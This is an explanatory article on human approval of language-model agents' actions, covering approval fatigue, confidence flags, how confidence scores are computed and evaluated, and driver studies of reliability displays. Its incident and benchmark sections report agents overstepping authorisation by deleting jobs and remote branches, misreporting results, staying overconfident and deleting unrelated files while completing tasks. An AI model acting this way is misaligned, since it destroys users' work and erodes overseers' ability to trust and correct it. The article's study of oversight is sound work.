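# Approval fatigue and confidence flags in human oversight of language-model agents

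## Approval prompts, confidence flags and how reviewers are measured

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model act as well as write. The model makes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and its input, such as a shell command to run or a file to change. A surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model produces an answer with no tool call. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, calls the surrounding program the harness. The harness also enforces permissions. Instructions to the model can affect what it tries to do, but they don't change what the harness allows.

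Tool calls can delete data or publish secrets, so many agents stop before some actions and issue an approval prompt, which is a request for a person to allow or refuse a single action. People who answer many of these prompts tend to look less and less closely, which is called approval fatigue. A common proposal for steering their attention is the confidence flag, a mark on a single action showing the system's confidence that the action is right.

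### One coding session

Anthropic's developer documentation describes a session that starts with the instruction "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model first uses the shell to run the project's tests with `npm test`, and three fail. It then reads auth.ts and the matching test file, edits auth.ts, and runs the tests again. All three pass, and the model ends with a short report. This small repair takes five tool calls, and a larger job can take dozens.

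The permission mode determines how many of the five reach a person. In Manual mode, the default until Anthropic began moving users to automatic checks in August 2026, Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Reads inside the working directory don't need approval. The repair of auth.ts would therefore trigger up to three prompts, one for the edit and one for each run of the tests.

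When the model first calls `npm test`, the harness checks its stored rules for one that denies the call, then for one that requires a prompt, then for one that allows it. If the rules don't settle whether the call can run, execution pauses and the harness sends the tool's name and input to the person's interface. Anthropic notes that the pause can last indefinitely. Its published example prompt contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command, a notice that the command requires approval, and four possible answers: yes; yes, without asking again for commands of this kind; yes, with a switch to automatic checks; and no.

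A plain yes runs the command and returns its output to the model. "Don't ask again" saves a rule that also covers future sessions in the same code repository, so one click can settle many later decisions. If the reviewer says no and adds a comment, the model receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and continues working. A no without a comment stops the turn. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a denial. The reviewer may therefore soon face a variant of the action they just rejected.

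Approving an agent's actions is a different job from reviewing its code, though the same developer usually does both. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, or reading a file can expose a secret, without leaving any trace in the code the agent delivers.

### Action, harm and confidence

An approval prompt can show the action, the harm it might do, and the system's confidence in it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most production prompts show a raw command on a single line. Some products ask for permission with no context, and a few also explain the risk.

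A reviewer can see a raw command without knowing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counted 31 reports, out of 290, in which uninformative prompts played a part. One example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

A harm label describes what could happen if the action goes ahead. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by reversibility (whether anyone can undo them) and by impact (how much damage they do if they are wrong). Anthropic used a single scale from 0 to 10 in its analysis of coding sessions, where overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

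In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions about whether to approve an agent's actions, using one of four interfaces. The first was a conventional prompt. The second added the action's arguments, the third added the applicable policy and a chronological log, and the fourth linked the same facts to show their cumulative consequence. The interfaces did not differ in what they showed about the agent's confidence.

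A confidence flag on an action estimates how likely the action is to be right, not how much damage it could do. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the model writes a confidence value and an explanation next to each action it chooses. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a second model, the checker, reads the user's task, the raw command and a report of the command's effects, then returns a verdict of allow or block, with its confidence in that verdict and a short reason. The checker could be very sure that it should block an action that the agent was equally sure it should take, so "95% confident" on a prompt means little unless the reader knows which model gave the number and what it refers to.

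Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two incidents, adapted from the company's internal log, that show how a harmful action can come with either low or high confidence. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The possible harm was serious, and a decent confidence score ought to have been low, because the target was a guess. In the other, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it issued a command to delete branches on the remote server. The deletion was irreversible, but the agent might not have registered any doubt about it. The log gives no confidence scores, so the confidence levels here are inferred. Anthropic classes such behaviour as overeager, meaning that it resembles reasonable problem-solving but goes beyond what the user authorised. A reviewer who relied on a confidence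 flag alone might well approve the branch deletion, while one with only a harm label would have to stop at every destructive command, including the many that users wanted.

The question about confidence flags is therefore whether, with the action already on the screen, the system's confidence changes what a busy person does on the two-hundredth prompt. A user could plausibly see that many in a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day, and users approve well over nine in ten of them. Workload also matters, meaning the demand that all of a person's current tasks place on their limited attention and time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that the user of an agent has to pursue their own goal while also judging each step, tracking the plan and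 foreseeing side effects.

### Two errors and how to count them

A reviewer can err by approving a harmful or wrong action, or by refusing an acceptable one. The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong actions that the reviewer refuses, and the false refusal rate is the share of acceptable actions refused. Engineers who test automatic checks call the false refusal rate the false-positive rate, and they report the false-negative rate, which is one minus the catch rate.

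In an invented example, an agent proposes 100 actions, 10 of them wrong, and the system flags 20 as low-confidence.

| | Carries a flag | Reviewer refuses | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or harmful | 8 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Acceptable | 12 | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| All actions | 20 | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The catch rate is 7/10, or 70%, and the false refusal rate is 9/90, or 10%. The flag's predictive value, the share of flagged actions that are wrong, is 8/20, or 40%. Predictive value depends heavily on how common wrong actions are. If only 10 actions in 1,000 were wrong, and the flag marked wrong and acceptable actions at the same rates as before, it would mark 8 wrong actions and 132 acceptable ones, lowering its predictive value to about 6%.

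Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer. The reviewer in the table decides correctly 88 times out of 100, but someone who approved everything without reading would be correct 90 times.

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, but good calibration doesn't guarantee that reviewers can use the confidence to find errors. If ten of an agent's 100 actions are bad and it labels all 100 "90% sure", it is perfectly calibrated, but the labels don't help reviewers find the ten bad actions.

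Catch rate and false refusal rate tend to move together, because a more suspicious reviewer refuses more of everything. Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists use for decisions under uncertainty, separates the reviewer's ability from this general leaning. It treats each action as giving the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Wrong actions give more on average, but the two bell curves overlap, and the reviewer refuses whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the curves, and response bias (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

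d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false refusal rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is about 0.52 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. For the reviewer in the table, d′ is about 1.81 and c is about 0.38. A d′ of zero would mean that the refusals were unrelated to the quality of the actions. A positive c means that the reviewer leans towards approval.

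Suppose that, two hundred prompts later, the same reviewer's catch rate has fallen to 30%. If false refusals have also fallen, to 1 in 90, then d′ is 1.76, practically unchanged, while c has risen to 1.41. The reviewer can still tell bad actions from good ones but requires far stronger evidence before refusing. If false refusals have stayed at 10%, d′ has dropped to 0.76, and the reviewer is no longer taking in what distinguishes the actions. Encouraging the reviewer to be more cautious might help in the first case, but it would help much less in the second, because a reviewer who has stopped reading would mostly refuse more good actions along with the bad.

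A catch rate alone cannot show whether reviewers recognize dangerous commands or just refuse often, and sometimes it is the only measure available. In Anthropic's controlled study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session, and the research vendor recorded whether they approved it. The published account gives no false refusal rate for them.

Leaning towards approval is not in itself a fault. If the aim is to keep total cost down, a reviewer should refuse only when the evidence is more likely under "wrong" than under "acceptable" by a factor of at least

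(share acceptable ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a false refusal ÷ cost of a missed wrong action).

With 90 acceptable actions to 10 wrong ones, and both kinds of error equally harmful, that factor is 9 and a sensible reviewer approves most actions. If missing a wrong action is nine times as harmful as a false refusal, the factor is 1 and the best c is zero. Researchers also have to apply a small correction when calculating d′ and c for a reviewer who refuses nothing, because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%. When a session contains only one or two wrong actions, that correction can account for much of the result.

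Much of the evidence on operators comes from other tasks, where the word "hit" has two nearly opposite meanings. In studies of alarms, a hit is answering a true alarm, which corresponds to refusing a flagged wrong action. In studies of advice, a hit is accepting correct advice, which corresponds to approving an acceptable action proposed by the agent. An advice study of the reviewer in the table would report a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate (wrong advice accepted) of 30%. Subtracting each from 100% gives the false refusal rate of 10% and the catch rate of 70%. Sensitivity is the same either way, but the sign of c changes. "More hits" after a confidence cue may therefore mean that people caught more errors, or only that they agreed more often. Alarm studies also count hits only among problems for which an alarm sounded, so they would exclude the two wrong actions in the table that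 carry no flag.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Automation bias and approval fatigue can both lead a person to approve something they should have refused, but their causes differ. Automation bias comes from the weight a person gives to the machine's judgement, so even a fresh, attentive reviewer can show it on the first prompt. Approval fatigue builds up with repetition and requires no trust in the agent. Someone who thinks poorly of the agent may still press "yes" for the two-hundredth time to get on with the work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that a record of repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure rather than growing trust.

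Automation bias and approval fatigue can be told apart by using different comparisons. Automation bias shows up when people who see the system's wrong suggestions make more errors than people who judge the same cases unaided. Approval fatigue shows up when the same reviewers, given equally difficult actions, catch fewer bad ones late in a session than early on. Confidence flags could worsen one problem and reduce the other. A high-confidence flag is another suggestion from the system, so it may deepen automation bias from the start. A low-confidence flag interrupts the run of identical prompts and may restore some scrutiny, at least until reviewers habituate to it, responding less because it keeps appearing without consequence.

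## Where an agent's confidence flag comes from and what it can tell

A low-confidence flag helps a tired reviewer only if it marks bad actions more often than good ones, and that depends on how the system computes the confidence score behind it. The system can ask the model how sure it is, use the probabilities the model assigned to the command's tokens, or run the model several times and count how often it proposes the same command. It can also use a separate predictor trained on earlier actions labelled right or wrong. Researchers test these scores against a benchmark's answer key, usually without human reviewers, so the results don't show how reviewers would use the scores.

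### Calibration and discrimination

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far stated confidence is from the truth on average. To calculate it, researchers sort actions into groups by confidence, take the gap in each group between the mean confidence and the share of actions that were right, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (actions in group ÷ all actions) × |share right − mean confidence|

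A different measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), captures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right action has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means every right action has a higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, wrong actions tend to have higher confidence than right ones.

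Suppose again that 10 of 100 actions are wrong, and that we have two invented confidence scores for them. Score A, from the earlier example, is an uninformative "90% sure" for every action. Score B gives 99% to most actions and 95% to the rest.

| | Actions | Wrong | Confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 100 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| Score B, higher group | 80 | 2 | 99% | 97.5% |
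| Score B, lower group | 20 | 8 | 95% | 60% |

Score A has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Score B has an ECE of 0.8 × 0.015 + 0.2 × 0.35, or about 0.08. Under score B, a right action falls in the higher group and a wrong one in the lower group with probability 78/90 × 8/10, or about 0.69. The two fall in the same group with probability 0.28, and AUROC counts ties as half, so score B's AUROC is about 0.83. Score B is worse calibrated but much more useful, because flagging every action scored at 95% would cover eight of the ten wrong actions.

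Poor calibration is also the easier fault to repair. Relabelling score B's groups as 97.5% and 60% brings its ECE to zero and leaves its AUROC at 0.83, because the order of the actions hasn't changed, but relabelling score A doesn't help. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents how likely a finished patch was to solve its task. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the ECE was 0.42 and the AUROC was only 0.58. Fitting a curve from stated confidence to actual success cut the ECE to 0.01, but this kind of correction preserves the ranking, so the corrected confidences would still have given a reviewer little help in separating good patches from bad.

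AUROC can also overstate how useful a confidence score is. Benchmarks often record only whether the whole attempt succeeded and label every step with that outcome. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates several things that the usual pooled figure mixes. A score that tracks only task difficulty will do well when steps from hard tasks are compared with steps from easy ones, but it would rate every step of a hard task the same, so it wouldn't help a reviewer choose which steps to read. The paper's stricter version compares confidences only between attempts at the same task, at the same step. Even this tests whether confidence predicts that the attempt will fail, which is slightly different from identifying whether the current action is the bad one.

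### Asking the model

The simplest source is the model's own statement, a number it gives when instructed to report its confidence. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), the model writes an integer from 0 to 100 as the final field of each tool call, after its reasoning and the call's other arguments. The wording of the instruction matters a good deal. Here the model must estimate how likely the step is to retrieve relevant information, and go below 50 if, for example, a query is vague or repeats an earlier one. A flag based on that field would indicate the step's likely usefulness, but nothing in the quoted instruction concerns damage the step might cause.

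Overconfidence is the best-documented failure. Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs, and had a fresh agent built on the same model judge each patch.

| Model | Mean stated chance of success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

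These estimates are for whole tasks, so applying the findings to single actions is an inference. Estimates made during a run are closer to what a flag would need, but they aren't encouraging. Claude's mean estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and the decline was almost the same in successful and failing runs. An agent's statements in ordinary prose can be just as poor a guide to results. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent reported that its "pipeline is in strong state" when its average return was about 17, against 3,395 for the baseline it was trying to beat.

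Changing the question helps somewhat. When Kaddour and colleagues told the judging agent to look for bugs before estimating a patch's chance of success, its estimate for one patch that did fail fell from 85% to 25%, because it now detected that a later function would drop the new field. Across all tasks, though, the bug-hunting prompt lowered GPT's estimates about equally for good and bad patches. It lowered Claude's and Gemini's estimates more for bad patches, but with 100 tasks neither difference was statistically significant.

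Developers can also train a model to report its confidence. *DualStake* (2026) describes methods that add a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and one given with 60% confidence scores 0.36. Over many cases, the model minimizes its average penalty by stating its true chance of being right. This rewards the model for distinguishing the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong, but only as far as it has some signal that separates them.

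### Reading token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a tool call gives the probability of that exact call. Twelve tokens at 95% each give 54%, so long commands look doubtful just because they are long. Many methods use the geometric mean instead, which is 95% in this example.

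Neither version measures whether the action is right. The commands `npm test` and `npm run test` do the same thing, and a model evenly split between them would assign a low probability to each. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note that researchers can group ordinary-language answers by meaning, but that whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences in the task. The more immediate obstacle is that the developer interfaces for the leading closed models hide these probabilities.

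Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, get around this with a second model that is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and inspect its parameters. This model reads the same context and the proposed call, and the system uses its probabilities. In one method, the system asks the model whether the call is correct and reads the probability it gives to "yes". Another method measures how likely each argument value is under the model, then subtracts how likely the value would be without the user's request. A refund amount with no basis in the customer's message would score badly, even if the amount were ordinary.

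On difficult coding problems, the "yes" probability had an AUROC of 0.825, against 0.598 for the agent's own stated confidence, but that comparison covered only 139 solutions and used a large second model. With a smaller second model, the argument score beat stated confidence by 0.07 to 0.28 for three other agents on one set of tool calls, while the "yes" probability, pooled over five datasets, beat it by 0.022, a small but significant difference. In a cleaner comparison that used the same model for both scores, reading the probability of the model's verdict instead of asking it for a number out of 100 raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets. Much of the information a model could give about its uncertainty seems to be lost when it has to state it as a number. Argument scores also help reviewers by pointing to the value that looks wrong, which a single percentage doesn't do.

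### Repeating the call

For the third source, the system gives the model the same context several times with some randomness and measures how often the results match. If four of five repeats propose the same command, the score is 80%.

Measuring agreement across repeated samples works when a model's answers vary more where it is likely to be wrong, and current agents' answers often don't. A model that makes the same mistake in five out of five samples gets the highest confidence score. The two closed models that Zhao and colleagues tested produced an identical call 94–96% of the time, and agreement predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62. For two open-weight models whose answers varied more, the AUROC was 0.76 to 0.81.

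Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared the main families of scores on five models and four sets of tool-using tasks. When they froze the conversation and resampled only the next action, as an approval prompt would require, AUROC was at most 0.588, though they tested this with only one model on one set of tasks. Agreement across entire runs did better, with a mean AUROC of 0.705 when they used the best such measure for each model and dataset. But those runs have to be completed, so on a live system the agent would have to carry out the actions awaiting approval, unless the developer can supply a realistic copy of the environment for the repeated runs.

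### Training a predictor

A trained predictor learns from labelled past actions, and something measurable about each one, to output a probability or a grade. This measurable input can be the model's internal activations, the numbers its network computes as it writes. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predict task success from activations at the points where an agent chooses its actions, and from how the activations change over a run. On shell, database and Python tasks with three open-weight models, their predictors beat baselines that used only the generated text and its probabilities. The predictors needed no repeated runs or special prompts.

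A developer needs a model's activations and labels to train a predictor, and the predictor learns patterns specific to that model. Outsiders can't obtain activations from closed models.

### Argus and the problem of transfer

The broadest test of how well such methods carry over is Argus, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) applied 27 methods to four open-weight models on four datasets. Each item pairs an instruction with a screenshot, and the agent's click is correct if it lands inside the target. Only eight methods could be used on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because these models' internals are not accessible.

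On the open-weight models, methods that use internal activations were the most dependable, with AUROCs mostly between 0.76 and 0.89. The order of the methods was also fairly consistent. Kumar and colleagues ranked them for each combination of model and dataset and correlated the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The mean correlation over 120 pairs of rankings was 0.705, and rankings matched most closely between datasets for the same model.

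Method rankings on an open-weight model had a mean correlation of only 0.08 with rankings on the closed models. The twelve comparisons ranged from −0.76 to +0.88, and the confidence interval includes zero. On this evidence, a developer who finds the best method for an open model learns almost nothing about which to use with a closed one. Twelve comparisons from a single open model can't rule out modest transfer, but the spread alone makes it risky to assume a method will carry over. Rankings hardly agreed among the closed models either, with a mean correlation of 0.127.

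Stated confidence varies widely in how well it separates right clicks from wrong ones. On one dataset of simple screens, Gemini's stated confidence did so with an AUROC of 0.966, while a similar question put to Claude Sonnet on a desktop dataset gave 0.478, slightly worse than chance. The Gemini figure may be unusual. Gemini hit only 45% of targets on a dataset where GPT-5.4 hit 87%, and its confidences bunched at zero and one, so many of its misses may have been gross errors that were easy to recognise.

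Argus tests single clicks, so it is a good match for a flag on one action but is weak evidence about long runs. Bouchard and Chauhan found similar instability over whole runs. They asked a model whether its run had succeeded and used the probability of "true" as the confidence score. This gave AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 on one set of tasks and 0.23 to 0.66 on airline bookings, where samples were small. Anyone adding confidence flags to an agent's approval prompts therefore has to collect labelled actions from that agent on the same kind of work, and check the flags again when the model changes.

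### OS-Kairos: asking for help when unsure

*OS-Kairos* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores an agent's actions and uses the scores to decide when to involve a person. Cheng and colleagues started with an open-weight agent that operates phone apps. As the agent worked through a set of instructions, GPT-4o proposed its own action at each step, compared it with the agent's, and graded the agent's action from 1 to 5. They then trained the agent to write a grade itself after every action. If the grade is below 4, the agent stops and asks for help; otherwise it continues on its own. Where to set such a threshold depends on how many interruptions a person can handle.

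The agent completed 88% of tasks on the study's own test set. The untrained agent completed 14%, but a fairer comparison is the 56% completed by a version that had ordinary training on the same data and never asked for help. The help behind the 88% figure did not come from a person. Whenever the agent asked, the evaluation inserted the correct action from the answer key, which is equivalent to a helper who is never wrong, tired or busy.

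In a smaller live test of 50 instructions on real phones, the agent completed 32% with GPT-4o as its helper and 70% with human help, so the quality of the help accounted for much of the gain. The human helpers gave guidance at a step that was hard for the agent, whereas someone answering approval prompts has to judge an action the agent has already proposed.

On the study's test set, the agent's grades fell on the same side of the threshold as the reference grades 87% of the time. With a different model as critic, the figure was 58%. The reference grades come from the critic, so the agent has in part learned to predict how another model would grade its work.

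On a harder public benchmark, with the answer key still supplying the correct action at every flagged step, OS-Kairos got 87.5% of steps right but completed only 24.5% of tasks. A task counted as complete only if every step was correct.

### How small errors add up

If each step is independently right with probability p, a run of T steps is faultless with probability p^T. At 99% per step, a run of 100 steps has about a 37% chance of being faultless. To raise that chance to 90%, each step would have to be right about 99.9% of the time.

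Real steps aren't independent. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that each succeed half the time, so that 50% is a calibrated confidence for both. Multiplying gives 25%. If both steps depend on the same fair coin landing heads, the true chance of a clean run is 50%. If one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero. For two steps with correlation ρ, the chance that both succeed is

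p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In a simulated household environment, Lin and colleagues found positive dependence between steps for both models they tested there, and simple multiplication underestimated the runs' reliability. Agents can also notice and repair mistakes. The 37% figure therefore illustrates the risk of long runs, but it is a poor forecast for any particular agent.

Dependence between errors doesn't change their expected number. An agent that is right 99% of the time takes one wrong action per hundred on average, whether its errors come singly or in clusters.

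Combining the step scores into one warning for the whole run is also difficult. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) mentions two common rules, multiplying the scores and taking the lowest. Taking the lowest ignores the number of steps, so a hundred steps scored at 99% each still give 99%. When Bouchard and Chauhan applied this rule to one model's token probabilities, it gave an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks and 0.24 on telecom tasks. Lin and colleagues ran agents for up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone. They also found that averaging over all steps hid overconfidence late in long runs. Approval fatigue should also be worst late in a session.

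### Sure, unsure, reversible, irreversible

Even a confidence score that perfectly separated correct actions from mistakes would not show how much harm a mistake would do. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file with emailing the wrong person. The two mistakes can be equally likely, but only the first is easy to undo. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an early irreversible action can limit which corrections remain possible later, so the harm it does includes everything that follows from it.

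| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent sure** | Edits a file under version control. No flag, and a mistake costs minutes. | Deletes branches on a remote server. No flag, and a mistake can destroy work. |
| **Agent unsure** | Opens one of two files with similar names. A flag, with little at stake. | Emails one of two people with the same name. A flag, in time to prevent harm. |

A low-confidence flag shows that the agent is unsure about an action, but it doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent has a 40% chance of opening the wrong file, which would do 1 unit of harm, and a 2% chance of deleting the wrong branches, which would do 1,000 units. The expected harm is 0.4 units for opening the file and 20 units for deleting the branches. The agent flags only the first action, although the second deserves fifty times the attention.

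Argus shows a milder version of this mismatch. A wrong click can miss by a few pixels or land on an unrelated control. On open-weight models, the method that best detected wrong clicks also best ranked them by how far they missed in only 2 of 16 model-dataset combinations.

The top right cell of the table is also difficult because it depends on what counts as "right". *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term harmful success for a run in which an agent completes the user's task but also deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls. If a confidence score is meant to predict task success, such a run counts as a success, and a better predictor will give it a higher score. For example, a software test that checks only the repaired function will miss a file deleted elsewhere. Some benchmarks used by Zhao and colleagues apply a stricter label, comparing each tool call with a reference call, and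 can mark an unrequested call as wrong.

The agent that deleted remote branches when its user asked it to "clean up old branches" had misread how far its permission went. It may well have carried out the deletion exactly as it intended, in which case it would have confidently said yes if asked whether the command was correct. It would be better to ask whether the user had authorised the deletion, but an agent that has misunderstood its instructions would probably get that wrong with the same confidence, and so raise no flag.

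A gate can stop actions because they are irreversible, whether or not the agent has doubts. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested such a gate on agents whose users falsely accused them of mistakes, which led some agents to undo correct work. The gate blocked destructive calls until the agent cited evidence from the files or the user confirmed a second time. Across GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, it reduced damaging over-corrections by about 72%, although agents still admitted to errors they hadn't made more often with the gate than with a written rule demanding evidence.

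## Whether busy operators look at reliability displays

A flag that marks the right action doesn't help if the reviewer doesn't look at it. The same problem arises with reliability displays, which show operators of robots, automated cars and aircraft how far to rely on an automated system, either overall or at that moment. A common worry is that operators neglect these displays when busy, which is when they most need a quick guide to what to check.

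A direct test would give people a reliability display, record how often they looked at it, and vary how demanding the rest of their work was. Experiments tend to do only one or two of these things. Their participants supervised simulated vehicles and robots, so the results apply only by inference to people approving an agent's actions.

### The SEEV model of attention

The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues developed the SEEV model to predict where an operator will look next. The letters stand for salience (how strongly an area stands out, for instance by flashing), effort (how far the eyes or head must move to reach it), expectancy (how often the operator expects to find something new there) and value (how much that information matters). In a simple version, each area of the workspace gets a score:

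score = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Researchers can weight the terms differently, and some versions multiply expectancy by value. The chance that the operator looks at an area next is that area's score divided by the total for all areas. An ideal operator would choose where to look by expectancy and value alone. Salience and effort help explain why real operators glance at a flashing light that doesn't matter, or fail to check a useful screen behind them.

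Suppose an operator has a demanding main task and a small reliability gauge off to one side. In this example, each term has an invented score from 0 to 3, and effort is subtracted from the sum of the other three. The gauge scores 1 for salience, 1 for effort, 1 for expectancy and 2 for value, a total of 3. The main task scores 1, 0, 1 and 2, a total of 4, so the gauge gets 3/7 of the operator's looks, or 43%. If the main task speeds up and its expectancy rises to 3, its total becomes 6 and the gauge's share falls to 33%, although the gauge hasn't changed. Moving the gauge into the main display would reduce its effort to 0 and raise its share to 40%. Leaving it where it was but making it flash, with a salience of 3, would raise its share to 45%.

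The model therefore predicts that busy operators will look less at a separate gauge, but not that they will ignore it. It also predicts that operators will rarely look at a gauge for dependable automation, whatever their workload. Such a gauge is nearly always green, so operators learn to expect nothing new from it and may miss a gradual change. The gauge's value also falls if operators can see the same trouble directly, for example by looking at the road.

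### Eye tracking in automated cars

Some of the best evidence that occupied people look at a reliability display comes from a driving simulator. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, put 34 drivers in a simulated automated car for 20 minutes and gave them visual search puzzles to solve on a tablet. Intermittent fog made the car's sensors less reliable. One group saw the car's uncertainty displayed in the instrument cluster as a heartbeat, which ranged from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog. The screen turned red for half a second whenever the rate rose. The other group drove through the same fog without the display.

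Drivers who had the heartbeat display spent about 12% of their time looking at it before an emergency takeover. When conditions changed from clear air to thick fog, the display's share of their gaze rose by about 7 percentage points and the tablet's share fell by about 22 points. Drivers without the display did not significantly change where they looked, even though the fog was visible through the windscreen.

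The group with the display also solved fewer puzzles, even when the heartbeat was at its slowest, and reported more effort. Its members particularly disliked having to keep checking for changes. Kunze and colleagues suspect that people would not keep this up over longer use, especially if the car was driving safely. In a doctoral thesis, Kunze attributes the extra effort to more frequent glances at the display, then turns to peripheral displays, which people can take in without looking straight at them.

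A larger study gives less reason for optimism. In *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024) had 215 people take a simulated 14-minute drive while short documentaries played on a head-up display, which overlays images on the view of the road. For one group, coloured bars beside the video grew and turned from green to red as the car's uncertainty rose. For another, a message to check the environment replaced the video whenever uncertainty was high. A third group had both, and a fourth had only the video.

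| Group | Mean time looking at the video area, whole drive | Same, at low or medium uncertainty only |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 473 s | 430 s |
| Bars | 512 s | 465 s |
| Interruptions | 376 s | 352 s |
| Bars and interruptions | 355 s | 332 s |

The bars did not draw people's eyes away from the video. The group with bars watched it for longer than the group with only the video, though the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups with interruptions watched it significantly less than either of the other groups. The right-hand column leaves out the interruptions, so these people also looked away more when the video was playing normally. Gerber and colleagues noticed that after an interruption, people glanced back at the road at regular intervals.

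Gerber and colleagues suggest that drivers often ignored the bars when nothing else reinforced them. The gaze data don't quite establish this, because the reported times are for looking at the video area, not for glances at the bars. The bars were close enough to the video to see with peripheral vision, so some drivers may have noticed them turn red and carried on watching the video.

Another possibility is that green bars reassured people that they could safely look away from the road. Kunze and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which drivers with a seven-bar uncertainty display looked away from the road for longer than a control group, yet took over faster. But reassurance explains Gerber's results poorly, because the group with bars seemed most fixed on the video when uncertainty was high, and was late to look at a pedestrian who threatened to step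 into the road. These two observations are weaker evidence than the timings because they come from one researcher's repeated viewing of the gaze recordings.

The SEEV model plausibly explains why the heartbeat display got more attention than the bars. The heartbeat display flashed when uncertainty rose, which made it more salient. The drivers who used it had also practised for 30 to 40 minutes, with several emergency manoeuvres, so they had reason to think a failing system mattered. They also had to look at the display to read the number. No experiment has isolated these factors, and neither study varied workload, so the two results don't show whether drivers look less at a display as they get busier.

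### Missed health bars and unnoticed lights

A study of only six drivers, *Design Implications of Drivers’ Engagement with Secondary Activities During Highly-Automated Driving* (Large, Burnett and colleagues, 2017), provides more direct signs of neglect. The drivers made the same simulated commute on five consecutive days, passing the time with whatever they had brought. A tablet in the centre console showed a "health bar" for the automated system, with markers that dwindled and changed from green to amber to red. On the fourth day, heavy fog turned the bar red shortly before an alarm sounded, after which the driver had five seconds to take control.

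Two drivers, one reading an article and the other watching a film, missed the change in the bar and did not realise they had to take over until the alarm sounded. Among the drivers who noticed the change, one put their hands on the wheel when the bar turned red, and another moved a laptop from their lap to the passenger seat and kept watching a film. The type of activity seems to have mattered as much as how busy people were. One participant often checked the bar while reading email or Facebook but "hardly noticed" it during videos.

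The drivers also had little reason to watch the bar. On the other four days it moved between green and amber, neither of which required action, and a spoken warning came a minute before each routine handover. In SEEV terms, both expectancy and value were low. The drivers who trusted the car most tended to glance at the bar least. The researchers coded behaviour from video and treated the study as qualitative, so the results show that people can overlook such a display but not how often they do.

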